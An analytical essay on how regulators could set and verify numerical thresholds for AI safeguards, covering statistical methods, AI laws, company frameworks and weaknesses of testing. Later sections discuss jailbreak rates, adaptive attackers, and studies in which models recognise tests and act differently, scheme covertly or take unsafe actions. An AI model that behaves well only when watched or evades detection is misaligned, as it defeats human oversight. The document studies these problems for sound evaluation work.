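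Levy and Perl want public deliberation to determine δ and standards bodies such as ISO to turn the result into technical standards. They take their figure of one in a billion from aviation, where regulators worked it out from accident records. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and roughly a tenth of these were caused by failures of aircraft systems. Regulators wanted new designs to do no worse, which meant at most one accident from system failures in ten million hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about 100 potentially catastrophic failure conditions, so each could have a probability of at most one in a billion per hour.

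AI regulators have no comparable accident record for many uses, as Levy and Perl recognise. They could still set stricter limits for worse harms, as aviation does. Aviation rules allow a failure that would seriously injure a few people to have a probability of up to one in ten million per flight hour, and they allow a higher probability for one that would only cause discomfort and extra work. An AI regulator might similarly set a much lower δ for help with weapons than for rude language.

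IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels. Each level sets one target range for dangerous failures in equipment that has to act no more than once a year, such as an emergency shutdown system, and another for equipment in frequent or continuous use.

| Level | Chance of failing when needed (used at most once a year) | Dangerous failures per hour (used more often) |
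|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

In *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems*, Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues (2023) show how to calculate the chance that a neural network fails when needed by adding up the probabilities of all the inputs it gets wrong. This requires the operational profile, which gives the probability of each input in real use. They argue that existing methods can't provide provable guarantees for such networks, partly because real environments are open-ended and the networks are too large to analyse.

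### Per hour, per request and per year

Suppose a regulator borrowed the strictest level in the middle column and allowed a chatbot to fail on one harmful request in 10,000. At that rate, a shutdown system that has to act once a year would fail about once in 10,000 years, while a chatbot that receives 10,000 harmful requests a day would fail about once a day.

Limits per hour and per request can differ just as much. A service that handles a million requests an hour and fails on one in a billion will fail about nine times a year. To meet aviation's limit of one failure in a billion hours, it could fail on only one request in 10¹⁵. The braking limit is also per hour, while RoMA measures failures per altered image. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces 108,000 an hour. If images failed independently and one failure were enough to cause an accident, the limit would be about one failure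 in 100 trillion images. But successive images are similar, and the car may need to miss a pedestrian in several of them to cause an accident. Testers would therefore have to study how failures cluster before they could convert one rate into the other.

Other published limits use longer periods. US bridge designers aim for a failure probability of about one in 4,300 over a bridge's lifetime, which is about three in a million per year if the bridge lasts 75 years. Drug regulators tolerate an extra cancer risk of one in 100,000 over a person's lifetime from certain impurities. The first figure is the risk that a structure fails and the second is a risk to one person, so they aren't directly comparable even when converted to the same period.

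A regulator could avoid these mistakes by starting from the amount of harm it will tolerate:

serious harms per year = harmful requests per year × failure rate per request × chance that a failure causes serious harm

Suppose a chatbot receives 3.65 million harmful requests a year, one harmful answer in 10,000 leads to serious harm, and the regulator will accept one such event in ten years. The chatbot may then give 1,000 harmful answers a year, so the failure bound δ is about one in 3,650. Testers can check this with roughly 11,000 trials that produce no harmful answers. The one-in-10,000 figure is the least certain, and if it were really one in 100, δ would have to be 100 times smaller.

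The same calculation gives a minimum effect for a mitigation. If the unprotected model fails on 5% of harmful requests, a filter has to remove about 99.5% of those failures to reach a failure rate of one in 3,650. If the unprotected model fails on only 0.05%, the filter has to remove about 45%. A 50% minimum would be far too low for the first model and slightly stricter than necessary for the second.

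### Building the test into the design

Developers usually design a mitigation and then test it. Some algorithms include the test in the design process and return only a design that passes.

Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced one family of such methods, called Seldonian algorithms, in *Science* in 2019. The user sets the conditions a solution must meet, such as an average effect of at least m and a limit on the share of settings where the effect falls below f. The algorithm splits the data in two, using one part to find a promising candidate and the other to calculate confidence bounds for it. If the bounds meet every condition, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise, it reports that it found no solution.

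Such an algorithm has at most an α chance of returning a solution that violates a condition. This holds however complicated the search was, because the search never used the held-out data. The guarantee requires the held-out data to be a random sample of the cases in deployment, and the confidence bounds to be valid for that kind of data. A developer who reruns the algorithm on the same held-out data after a failure loses the guarantee.

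Learn-then-test, a method Anastasios Angelopoulos, Stephen Bates and colleagues proposed in 2021, tunes an existing system. For example, a developer might need to choose the score at which a harmfulness filter blocks requests. The developer tests each possible cutoff on a calibration set of labelled examples kept for this purpose, and corrects for the number of cutoffs tested. With confidence 1 − α, every cutoff that passes meets the limit. The examples must be independent and come from the same distribution as the requests in deployment.

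Conformal risk control, from an overlapping group of researchers in 2022, has a weaker guarantee but is easier to satisfy. It applies when making the system stricter can never increase the harm, as with a blocking cutoff. If each harmful request either gets through or doesn't, the developer picks the loosest cutoff for which:

(harmful requests that get through + 1) / (calibration requests + 1) ≤ limit

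Suppose the limit is 1% and the developer has 999 harmful requests for calibration.

| Method | Requests that may get through | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Conformal risk control | 9 of 999 | The true rate is at most 1% on average over repeated calibrations |
| Learn-then-test, loosening the cutoff step by step until one fails | 4 of 999 | The true rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence |
| Learn-then-test, 20 cutoffs with a Bonferroni correction | 1 of 999 | The true rate is at most 1%, with 95% confidence |

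Suppose a filter tuned by conformal risk control lets exactly nine requests through, and any looser cutoff would let through a tenth. There is then about a 46% chance that the true rate of requests getting through is above 1%. That may be acceptable for a developer who recalibrates often, but a regulator certifying one particular filter needs the confidence level that learn-then-test provides. To apply either method to the floor, testers would count settings below f instead of requests that get through.

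*Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs* (Davidov, Feldman and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower bound on how many outputs a model will produce for a given prompt before an unsafe one. A model asked for a joke that would make one's grandfather laugh may produce many harmless answers before an offensive one. If each answer has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of being unsafe, the chance of 105 safe answers in a row is about 90%.

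Davidov and colleagues set a limit in advance on how many answers they generate for each prompt. They stop when a judge labels an answer unsafe or when they reach the limit. They train a model to predict from the prompt how many safe answers will come before the first unsafe one, then use separate prompts to correct predictions that are too optimistic. Some prompts reach their limit too early to show whether a prediction was right, so the others get extra weight. The method produces a lower bound on the number of safe answers for each new prompt, and aims for that bound to hold for a chosen share of prompts, such as 90%.

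The guarantee holds even if the answers to one prompt depend on each other, as they might when an attacker builds on earlier replies. But the prompts must be independent and come from the same distribution as those in deployment, and the testers can't extend a prompt's limit after seeing its answers. The guarantee applies to whatever the judge labels unsafe, whether or not the label is right.

The proven guarantee is weaker than the target. Suppose testers use 10,000 calibration prompts, want 95% confidence and give every prompt at least a 10% chance of a limit long enough to check its prediction. With a 90% target, Davidov and colleagues' formula then guarantees that the bound holds for at least about 65% of prompts. With 100,000 calibration prompts, the guaranteed share rises to about 82%. These guarantees cover all prompts together, so the bound could fail much more often for one type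 of prompt, such as requests in a particular language.

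## What do current laws and safety frameworks ask developers to prove?

None of the AI laws and agreements in the table sets a floor, a maximum failure rate or a minimum effect for a mitigation. The EU AI Act comes closest to a numerical test, because it requires developers of some systems to define probability thresholds before they test, but the developers choose the thresholds.

| Instrument | Must developers show a mitigation's effect? | Is there a number? | Who checks? |
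|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Indirectly, since the remaining risk must be acceptable | Developers set their own | Usually the developer, but an outside body for some products |
| EU Code of Practice, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, but signatories decide how much is enough | Signatories set their own | The EU's AI Office, often with outside evaluators |
| California SB 53 | No, but they must publish how they judge mitigations | No | The state |
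| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | No, these laws regulate the assessors | No | Approved or registered assessors, where developers use them |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in SB 53 | No | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| White House accord | No | No | An outside auditor or evaluator, with no legal enforcement |

### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act's strictest testing rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or forms part of a medical device. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these rules until December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

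Article 9 requires developers to reduce risks until the remaining risk is acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. They must also test the system against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A developer could meet this duty with the two-part test by choosing m, f and δ in advance. But it could also choose thresholds that almost any system would pass, and a regulator who objected would have no official figure to cite. Levy and Perl's scheme would provide one by having a public authority choose δ.

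Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and developers must declare the accuracy in the instructions for use. Suppose the maker of a hiring tool adds a filter to catch biased recommendations. The maker must judge the remaining bias acceptable and state the tool's accuracy. Neither article requires the maker to run the tool without the filter, so the maker may never learn the filter's effect.

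Developers assess their own compliance for most of the listed uses. An outside body assesses medical devices and some other products, and national authorities can inspect a developer's documents.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models have separate duties. They can demonstrate compliance by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework for managing risk, as Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) explain in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. The Code's safety chapter requires measurable tiers of risk but lets each company define its own. It also requires signatories to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable and to test whether their mitigations hold up against people trying to get around them.

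The chapter calls for outside evaluators in many cases, but companies don't have to sign the Code. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes outside evaluation in the EU as recommended but not required.

### State laws and the White House accord

California's SB 53, signed in 2025, requires developers of large models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, such as events that could kill more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The framework must describe how the developer applies mitigations and decides whether they are adequate, but the developer doesn't have to show that any mitigation has an effect of a particular size.

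A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, though Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. The fines may discourage companies from making precise commitments. If a company promised to keep successful jailbreaks below 1% and the rate reached 2%, the state would have a clear case, but it would struggle to prove that a company had broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

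Companies also have to send the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using models internally. The California Legislature's bill exempts these assessments from the state's public records law, so outside researchers can't use that law to obtain them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) defends SB 53's general approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, while government bodies verify their claims. The evidence can then inform later rules, whereas rules written too early might lock in policies that don't work. This is a good reason to keep m and f out of a statute, but a weaker reason to keep them out of guidance, which is easier to revise.

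Two California laws from September 2026 concern the people who assess AI systems. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme for "independent verification organizations" to assess these systems, starting on 1 January, according to a California State Senate press release. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. According to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*, the state has until 1 May 2027 to publish its criteria for verifiers and until 1 December 2027 to finish key work on the registry. The criteria for verifiers could include a minimum number of trials or a maximum error rate, α, without any change in the law.

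In November 2026, California's Government Operations Agency recommended much stricter rules after consulting four outside experts. The state would set baseline standards, and companies would need independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The L.A. Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026) reports that the full report is partly about making sure that auditors assess risks accurately and don't just provide "regulatory theater".

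The governor's summary proposes no numerical standard for safeguards. The recommendation closest to requiring proof of a mitigation is that developers of large systems be required to demonstrate emergency shutdown (CalMatters, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*). A single successful drill would prove very little about reliability, since the exact method for runs without failures would only show, with 95% confidence, that the chance of failure is at most 95%. The recommendations aren't law, and legislators can't introduce bills on them until 7 December.

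NPR reported in autumn 2026 that no law required outside evaluation. Illinois's SB 315 requires annual independent audits, but only from 2028. An audit may check only whether a company followed its own procedures. If those procedures set no threshold for how well a safeguard must work, a company could pass every year with one that barely works.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to monitor what their systems can do and whether they follow human intentions, and to have an independent auditor or evaluator assess their safety practices. In November, OpenAI named four outside evaluators and linked its agreements with them to the accord, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. One evaluator, Apollo Research, will study whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect a model working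 covertly against its developers. The study could produce a detection rate, which is close to a measured effect, but the accord doesn't set a minimum acceptable rate.

### Control thresholds in company frameworks

With so little in the law, the most detailed promises about safeguards are in the companies' own frameworks. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, describe how such a document could link a model's abilities to the strength of its safeguards:

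1. Someone sets a risk tolerance, such as at most a 10% chance per year that a language model enables an attacker to damage critical infrastructure. They think regulators should do this, through a democratic process.
2. The developer picks a key risk indicator, which is a measurable sign of danger, such as the model's score on a hacking test.
3. It also picks a key control indicator, which measures how well the mitigations work, such as the success rate of jailbreaks.
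4. A model of how the harm could happen shows what value the control indicator must reach once the risk indicator passes its threshold.
5. If the mitigations can't reach that value, development stops until they can.

In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark called Cybench triggers a requirement for a particular level of security. The purpose is to keep the annual chance of a certain amount of economic damage below 1%. (The published sentence puts the damage "below $500M", which presumably should be "above".)

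Any two of the risk tolerance, the risk threshold and the control threshold determine the third. If a mitigation reduces risk in proportion to its effect, the calculation is:

required effect = 1 − (tolerated risk / risk without the mitigation)

If the tolerance is a 1% chance of a major cyberattack per year and an unprotected model would create a 5% chance, the safeguards have to remove at least 80% of the risk. If the next model would create a 20% chance, they have to remove at least 95%. A control threshold therefore sets a minimum expected effect for the safeguards, which rises as models become more capable.

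The assumption that risk falls in proportion to the share of attempts blocked is often wrong. If a filter blocks 80% of attempts and an attacker makes ten independent attempts, at least one gets through about 89% of the time. To cut the risk from such an attacker by 80%, the filter would have to block about 98% of attempts. Step 4 therefore needs an estimate of how often attackers will try, as well as a test of the filter.

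Some control indicators measure a failure rate instead of a mitigation's effect. Stelling and colleagues give the example of requiring that jailbreaks succeed less than 1% of the time. The effect a mitigation needs to meet that threshold depends on how often the unprotected model fails. Campos and colleagues also suggest counting successful jailbreaks per month, but that number would double if traffic doubled, even if the filter stayed the same.

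A control threshold has no floor. Campos and colleagues want it to summarise the combined effect of all mitigations in one number, which makes thresholds easier to choose but can hide a setting where protection is weak. Mitigation A, which gave no protection in one setting out of ten, would meet a control threshold of 70%. A developer could fix this by adding a second threshold for the worst language or type of harm.

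### How graders rated the frameworks

Stelling and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria. The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A framework that combined the best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The scores were especially low on the parts needed for a numerical test. No company scored above 10% for measurable thresholds on its deployment safeguards, such as a maximum jailbreak success rate or a minimum refusal rate. None justified in advance why its safeguards would keep the remaining risk within its tolerance, and none expressed that tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

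Several companies described their targets in words. Anthropic's framework required that people with realistic resources be "highly unlikely to be able to consistently elicit" dangerous help from the model. Two honest testers could disagree about whether an attack that works three times in ten counts as consistent. A framework could instead score an attack by how many dangerous questions it gets answered, as Anthropic's bounty programme did, and set a limit on how often attackers may succeed.

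Companies did somewhat better on protecting models from theft. Google DeepMind scored 50% for measurable thresholds there because it referred to security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, and a published scale makes it easier to set a target.

Without a measurable threshold, a company can't show that its safeguards meet one, however much testing it does. It can report that a filter blocked 95% of attacks, but readers have to decide whether that was enough. The company can also wait until it has seen the result to decide what counts as enough.

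These grades measure what companies wrote down in 2025. Stelling and colleagues note that a company may do more or less than its framework promises, and that the scoring involved judgment. SaferAI also helped write G42's framework, which came third. Other graders rank the companies differently. AI Lab Watch, which looks at more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%, while Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead. The finding about missing thresholds is more reliable than the rankings, because anyone can check whether a document contains a number.

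### Five steps for evaluating safeguards

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the safeguards of leading models and has published advice on how developers should do it. The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* covers safeguards against misuse and sets out five steps:

1. **State the requirements.** The developer writes down what the safeguards must achieve, which attackers they must stop and what it is assuming.
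2. **Make a safeguards plan.** The plan covers safeguards within the system, such as filters, and controls on who can use it. It also covers maintenance, which keeps both effective over time.
3. **Document the evidence.** This can come from people attacking the safeguards, fixed sets of test prompts or automated attacks. Third parties should gather the evidence or review it.
4. **Plan regular reassessment.** New jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that worked at launch.
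5. **Decide whether it is enough.** The developer combines the evidence and the reassessment plan into a justification that the requirements are met, then shares it with outsiders for criticism.

The steps require evidence that safeguards work, but they are voluntary and set no numerical threshold. AISI's example of the first step turns a ban on using a model for malicious cyberattacks into a requirement that safeguards "must prevent" such use. Read literally, that means safeguards must be 100% effective, which no number of trials can establish. In practice, the developer would have to decide in step 5, after seeing the results, how much failure it can accept.

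The two-part test would move that decision to step 1. It could require a filter to remove at least 90% of harmful cyber assistance on average, and at least 70% in 95% of settings, with 95% confidence. Step 3 would then have a target sample size. Step 5 would still involve judgment, for example about whether the testers were as skilled as real attackers.

### The dispute over outside verifiers

Supporters of licensed verifiers want the government to set the goals and private specialists to do the testing. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI governance nonprofit Fathom, argues that this would "insulate the facts" from political decisions. Gillian Hadfield, one of the four experts California consulted, and Jack Clark of Anthropic have made a similar proposal. The government would license verifiers, and AI developers could choose to be assessed in return for some protection from lawsuits. Verifiers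 would compete to develop better tests, and the government could withdraw a verifier's licence if its clients failed to meet the government's standards.

Scholl criticizes this idea most directly in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit-rating agencies to rate bundles of loans, and could go to another agency if one refused to give the top rating. The penalties for bad ratings came years later and were too small to threaten the agencies, while a strict agency would have lost customers immediately. Scholl expects AI verifiers to face the same incentives, so they would do the minimum the government requires and compete on speed and cost.

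He also doubts that facts and politics can be kept apart, pointing out that vaccines are still a political issue despite the evidence that they are safe. One remedy for the rating agencies' problem was to assign them at random. Scholl objects that this would remove the competition that was supposed to produce better tests.

Evaluators already report pressure of this kind. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biology skills, agreed to assess OpenAI's Astra in five business days but got four, according to NPR. A voluntary standard for evaluators suggests that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. A staff member at METR, another evaluator, told California senators about "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies, according to CalMatters. These accounts show that evaluators depend on developers, but not that any evaluator has softened a finding.

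People have proposed several ways to reduce this dependence. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists suggests that companies and governments pay into a shared fund for evaluators. Anthropic has endorsed the idea. California's November report recommends that the state license verifiers and revoke the licences of those who lack independence or skill. It also suggests considering whether officials should assign evaluators to companies. Scholl's objection to random assignment is weaker if the state sets the test, because verifiers then have less need to compete over how to define safety.

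### What a numerical test would change

A published threshold would make a lenient verifier easier to catch. The regulator could secretly send each verifier ten filters that it knows fall short of the standard. If α is 5%, a verifier who ran the test properly would pass three or more of them about 1% of the time. The regulator could act on such a result within months, whereas the rating agencies' mistakes became obvious only after a crash.

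The two-part test would also give developers less reason to rush evaluations. At present, a shorter evaluation gives the evaluator less chance to find a problem, but under this test it would make passing harder. A verifier with time for only 20 settings couldn't certify a δ of 5%, even if all 20 were above the floor, so the developer would have to allow more time or go without a certificate.

Shopping for a verifier would be a problem even if every verifier were honest, because a developer who goes to several is retesting. The state would have to record every attempt and lower α accordingly, or assign each developer one verifier.

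Verifiers could still save money in ways that the threshold doesn't control, such as writing hundreds of near-identical prompts, hiring unskilled attackers or using a judge that misses subtle harm. Each would make a mitigation look better without changing m, f or δ. A regulator would therefore have to specify how verifiers sample and judge trials, and check a random selection of their work.

The political argument would move to the choice of numbers, which would be a matter of judgment, as FDA's 50% minimum was. Companies would lobby for a lower minimum or a narrower operational domain. But the public could at least see what the regulator had chosen, which is difficult when a framework specifies only "appropriate" safeguards.

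A legal minimum can also become a target. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Jefferson Public Radio that organisations tend to do the least they can when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. If the minimum were 50%, a developer whose filter had a proven effect of 55% would have little legal reason to improve it. The regulator could raise the minimum as better filters appeared, or publish each filter's measured effect so buyers could compare them.

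Access would still depend on the developer unless the law guaranteed it. To measure a filter's effect, verifiers have to test the model without it, which for dangerous subjects means handling the version the filter was meant to keep people from using. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed giving embedded evaluators access similar to what the company's own risk teams have. Anthropic could redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but not findings that were merely unfavourable. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* quotes Lilian Edwards, a law professor, as saying that redactions will be "a political and commercial question". A certificate could reduce the developer's discretion over redactions by listing in advance what must be public, including the settings tested, the number of trials and failures in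 each, and any earlier attempts.

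## What goes wrong when trials cannot be repeated?

A published count of trials and failures helps readers only if the trials were repeatable. Before 299 clean trials can bound a failure rate at 1%, three conditions have to hold:

- The system stays the same during the test and afterwards in use.
- The inputs in the test come from the same distribution as the inputs in use.
- Each trial is an independent draw.

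Nuclear engineers come close to meeting all three in their simulations, but AI testers rarely do. Kaur points out that a harm rate depends on the model and also on how testers try to elicit harm, score answers and sample prompts.

### Related trials

Test writers seldom compose 500 prompts from scratch. They often write a few dozen and then reword or translate each one. A filter that misses one version will probably miss the others, so ten versions of a prompt carry less information than ten unrelated prompts. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

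design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a group, not the minimum effect. ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always identical. The effective sample size is the number of prompts divided by the design effect.

In the earlier example with 500 prompts per version, the estimated effect was 60%, with an interval from 34% to 76%. Suppose each set of 500 actually consisted of 50 groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.3:

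1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.3, or 3.7.
2. The 500 prompts are worth 500/3.7, or about 135 independent ones.
3. The standard error of the log ratio grows by a factor of √3.7, from 0.257 to 0.494.
4. The 95% interval for the logarithm is −0.916 ± 1.96 × 0.494, or −1.885 to 0.052.
5. The effect is therefore between about −5% and 85%.

The estimate is still 60%, but the testers can no longer rule out that the mitigation does nothing. Adding more versions of the same 50 prompts would barely help, because the effective sample size can't exceed 50/0.3, or 167, and the lower bound can't rise above about 4%. To get the lower bound back to 34%, they would need 185 groups of ten.

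A correlation of 0.3 is plausible. Miller calculated standard errors for Anthropic models on MGSM, a set of 250 school maths questions, each asked in ten languages. Grouping the versions of each question raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points, which implies a correlation of about 0.28. The standard error tripled on a reading test with many questions about each passage, but rose by only 10% on another reading test. None of these tests measures harmful answers, so safety testers would have to estimate the correlation from their own data.

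Clustered standard errors do this automatically. For every pair of prompts in the same group, the calculation multiplies the two results' deviations from the average and adds the product to the variance. Pairs that deviate in the same direction widen the interval. The software library *evalci* (2026) runs this calculation on ordinary evaluation results and is free, so cost does not justify leaving it out. Kaur nevertheless found that almost no safety disclosures report an effective sample size or a correlation.

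Clustered standard errors fix the first part of the two-part test, the average, as long as testers have many groups and know which prompts belong together. They don't help when a run has no failures, because there is no variation from which to estimate the correlation, so testers have to assume one. For 500 clean prompts in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.3, the effective sample size is 135, and the exact formula gives an upper bound of 2.2%. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from group to group and gives a bound of about 1.4%. Both are well above the 0.6% bound for 500 independent prompts.

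Settings can be related too, which weakens the second part of the test. If a filter clears the floor in 60 independently drawn languages, testers can bound the share of failing settings at 4.9%. But if the languages fall into 20 families, and the filter always passes or fails in all the languages of a family together, the testers have only 20 independent draws and the bound rises to 14%.

AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, have the same problem within a single run. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) note in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* that each step depends on what came before it. A hundred safe steps in one task therefore can't count as a hundred independent trials.

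### Systems that change after the test

A certificate describes the system as tested, but developers keep changing it. They replace the model, adjust a filter's cutoff or connect new tools. Changing only the software around a model can also make a large difference. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of software flaws. With new supporting software, the same model exploited 71% on its first attempt. The test measured ability, not a safeguard, and the model is now old, but a limit on harm based on the first figure would have been badly wrong.

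The way people use a system can also drift. Anthropic argued in November 2026 that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations, according to Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*. A model may respond safely at first, then give harmful information after the user gradually changes the context.

Suppose a filter has an effect of 80% on single requests and 20% in long conversations. If long conversations make up 10% of harmful use during testing, the average effect is 74%. If their share later rises to 60%, the average falls to 44%, below a 50% minimum. The share of harmful use in which the effect is below a 30% floor also rises from 10% to 60%. The filter now fails both parts of the test, although neither it nor the model has changed.

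The obvious fix is to retest after every material change, as Levy and Perl propose. Bensalem and colleagues propose certifying an agent in three layers, which check its plan, its surroundings and its actions. If a developer replaces the language model, the layers can stay, but testers have to estimate each layer's success rate again from new runs.

Each new test of a 0.1% bound takes another 2,995 trials without a failure and, like any retesting, gives substandard versions more chances to pass. Somebody also has to decide which changes are material, and developers have an incentive to call their changes minor.

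An expiry date helps with changes that nobody reports or notices. Suppose changes serious enough to invalidate a certificate occur at random, on average once every six months. A certificate valid for a year then has an 86% chance of being invalidated before it expires, and one valid for three months has a 39% chance. A shorter term limits how long people rely on an invalid certificate, but a serious change can still happen the day after the test.

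Bensalem and colleagues would prefer a guarantee that weakens gradually as conditions move away from those tested. To calculate how much it should weaken, testers would need to measure the distance between two behaviours. They can do this for a robot's speed or position, but nobody yet has a suitable measure for the meaning of language.

### Adversaries who adapt

A mitigation's past failure rate may not predict its future one, because attackers look for requests it misses. Suppose a filter fails on only one type of request, which makes up 0.1% of the test. Testers would correctly estimate a failure rate of 0.1%. If attackers discover the weakness and half of all harmful requests become that type, the failure rate rises to 50%, even though the filter hasn't changed.

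Attackers can choose their setting, which especially undermines the floor. A regulator who sets δ at 5% accepts that a mitigation may fail in 5% of settings, assuming that those settings account for a small share of use. But they may attract most of the attacks. For a harm that one determined person could cause, the effect in the weakest setting may matter more than the average effect or the share of settings that pass.

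One repair is to repeat the whole attack campaigns that Kaur counts as single trials. The repetitions are independent only if each starts from the beginning, with a different operator or a new random seed and no shared information. If 59 such campaigns all failed, testers could say with 95% confidence that at most 5% of similar campaigns would succeed. But if attackers then ran 100 campaigns a year, each with a 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in a year would be 99%. The successful attacker could publish the method, and later campaigns would no longer be independent.

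The result also covers only attackers who are no better than the evaluators. Barnett and Thiergart argue that misuse testing works only if evaluators are better than attackers at finding dangerous uses. Developers can give evaluators an advantage, such as a version of the model without safety training, but attackers gain the same advantage if someone steals or publishes the model's weights. Evaluators can probably outperform amateurs but may not match a government, whose abilities are secret and therefore hard to measure.

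A related problem is that a developer can train a mitigation to recognise known attacks without making it better at stopping new ones. To check for this, a verifier can write new prompts after the developer has finished the mitigation, use them once and compare the results with those from older prompts. Kaur recommends reporting the gap between the two. A small gap is encouraging, but the new prompts contain only attacks the verifier thought of, and they too become outdated once attackers have had time to study the mitigation.

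### Models that recognise tests

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a virus in a drug trial can't do. Researchers call the ability to distinguish tests from real use "evaluation awareness", which needn't imply consciousness. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that it rose from 2% to 20.6% during one OpenAI training run.

More recent models are good at telling tests from real interactions when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real interactions and asked them which were which. They scored each model by the chance that it would rate a random test as more test-like than a random real interaction, so guessing would score 0.5. The scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model did best in each of the three commercial families. *Evaluation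 Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) also reports evaluation awareness across 37 open models.

A model that can recognise a test when asked won't necessarily think about it unprompted, and neither proves that the model will behave differently. The evidence on behaviour is mixed. In *SayDo* (2026), a benchmark in which language models control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous tasks where its written reasoning mentioned a possible test and 39% of those where it didn't. The difference might have another cause, such as suspicion being more common on easier tasks. In one case, a model reasoned that refusing might be the correct answer, decided that the test probably called for pouring a substance anyway, and poured it.

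Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence of whether that awareness affects its behaviour. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) reports that in OpenAI and Apollo's work, covert behaviour increased when researchers suppressed reasoning about being tested and decreased when they introduced it. Anthropic suppressed internal activity associated with test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in some cases misbehaviour increased. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that the model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Anthropic suspected that the model wasn't trying to deceive, and that recognising a test made ethical principles more prominent in its reasoning. But Anthropic couldn't rule out that awareness partly explained the low rates of deception.

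A model's motive for behaving differently in tests makes no difference to the statistics. Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as the rate of a behaviour in test-like conditions minus its rate in conditions like real use. In their example, a model schemes in 5% of tests, and the safety claim is that it schemes in at most 10% of real cases. If the differential is −20 percentage points, the model schemes in 25% of real cases, and the claim is false.

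More trials can't reveal that gap. A result of 5% has a 95% interval of about 3.7–6.5% with 1,000 tests and 4.9–5.1% with 100,000. Both intervals exclude the true rate in use, because every trial measures behaviour under test-like conditions. Mixing test-like conditions with those of real use doesn't help if testers report only the overall average. Vishwarupe and colleagues prove this with two imaginary models. One shows a behaviour in every test and never in use, while the other shows it half the time in both. Both models average 50% when the two conditions are mixed equally.

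Kaur reaches a similar conclusion for a model that adopts a single strategy once it infers that it is in a test. All the results then depend on that one strategy, which limits how much evidence they can provide in total. Suppose a fifth of unsafe models would recognise every test and behave well throughout. At least a fifth of unsafe models would then pass a test of any length, so a pass could never cut the odds that a model is unsafe by more than a factor of five. A regulator who started with even odds would still face at least a one-in-six chance that the model was unsafe. Cutting the odds a hundredfold would require that no more than 1% of unsafe models could do this.

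Test recognition therefore undermines both parts of the two-part test. It also undermines the error rate α, which allows for bad luck in sampling but not for differences between the model's behaviour in tests and in use. Training methods seem more vulnerable to this problem than simple filters, because a safety training method could halve the harm rate in tests partly by making the model better at recognising them. Its effect in use would then be smaller than the measured effect.

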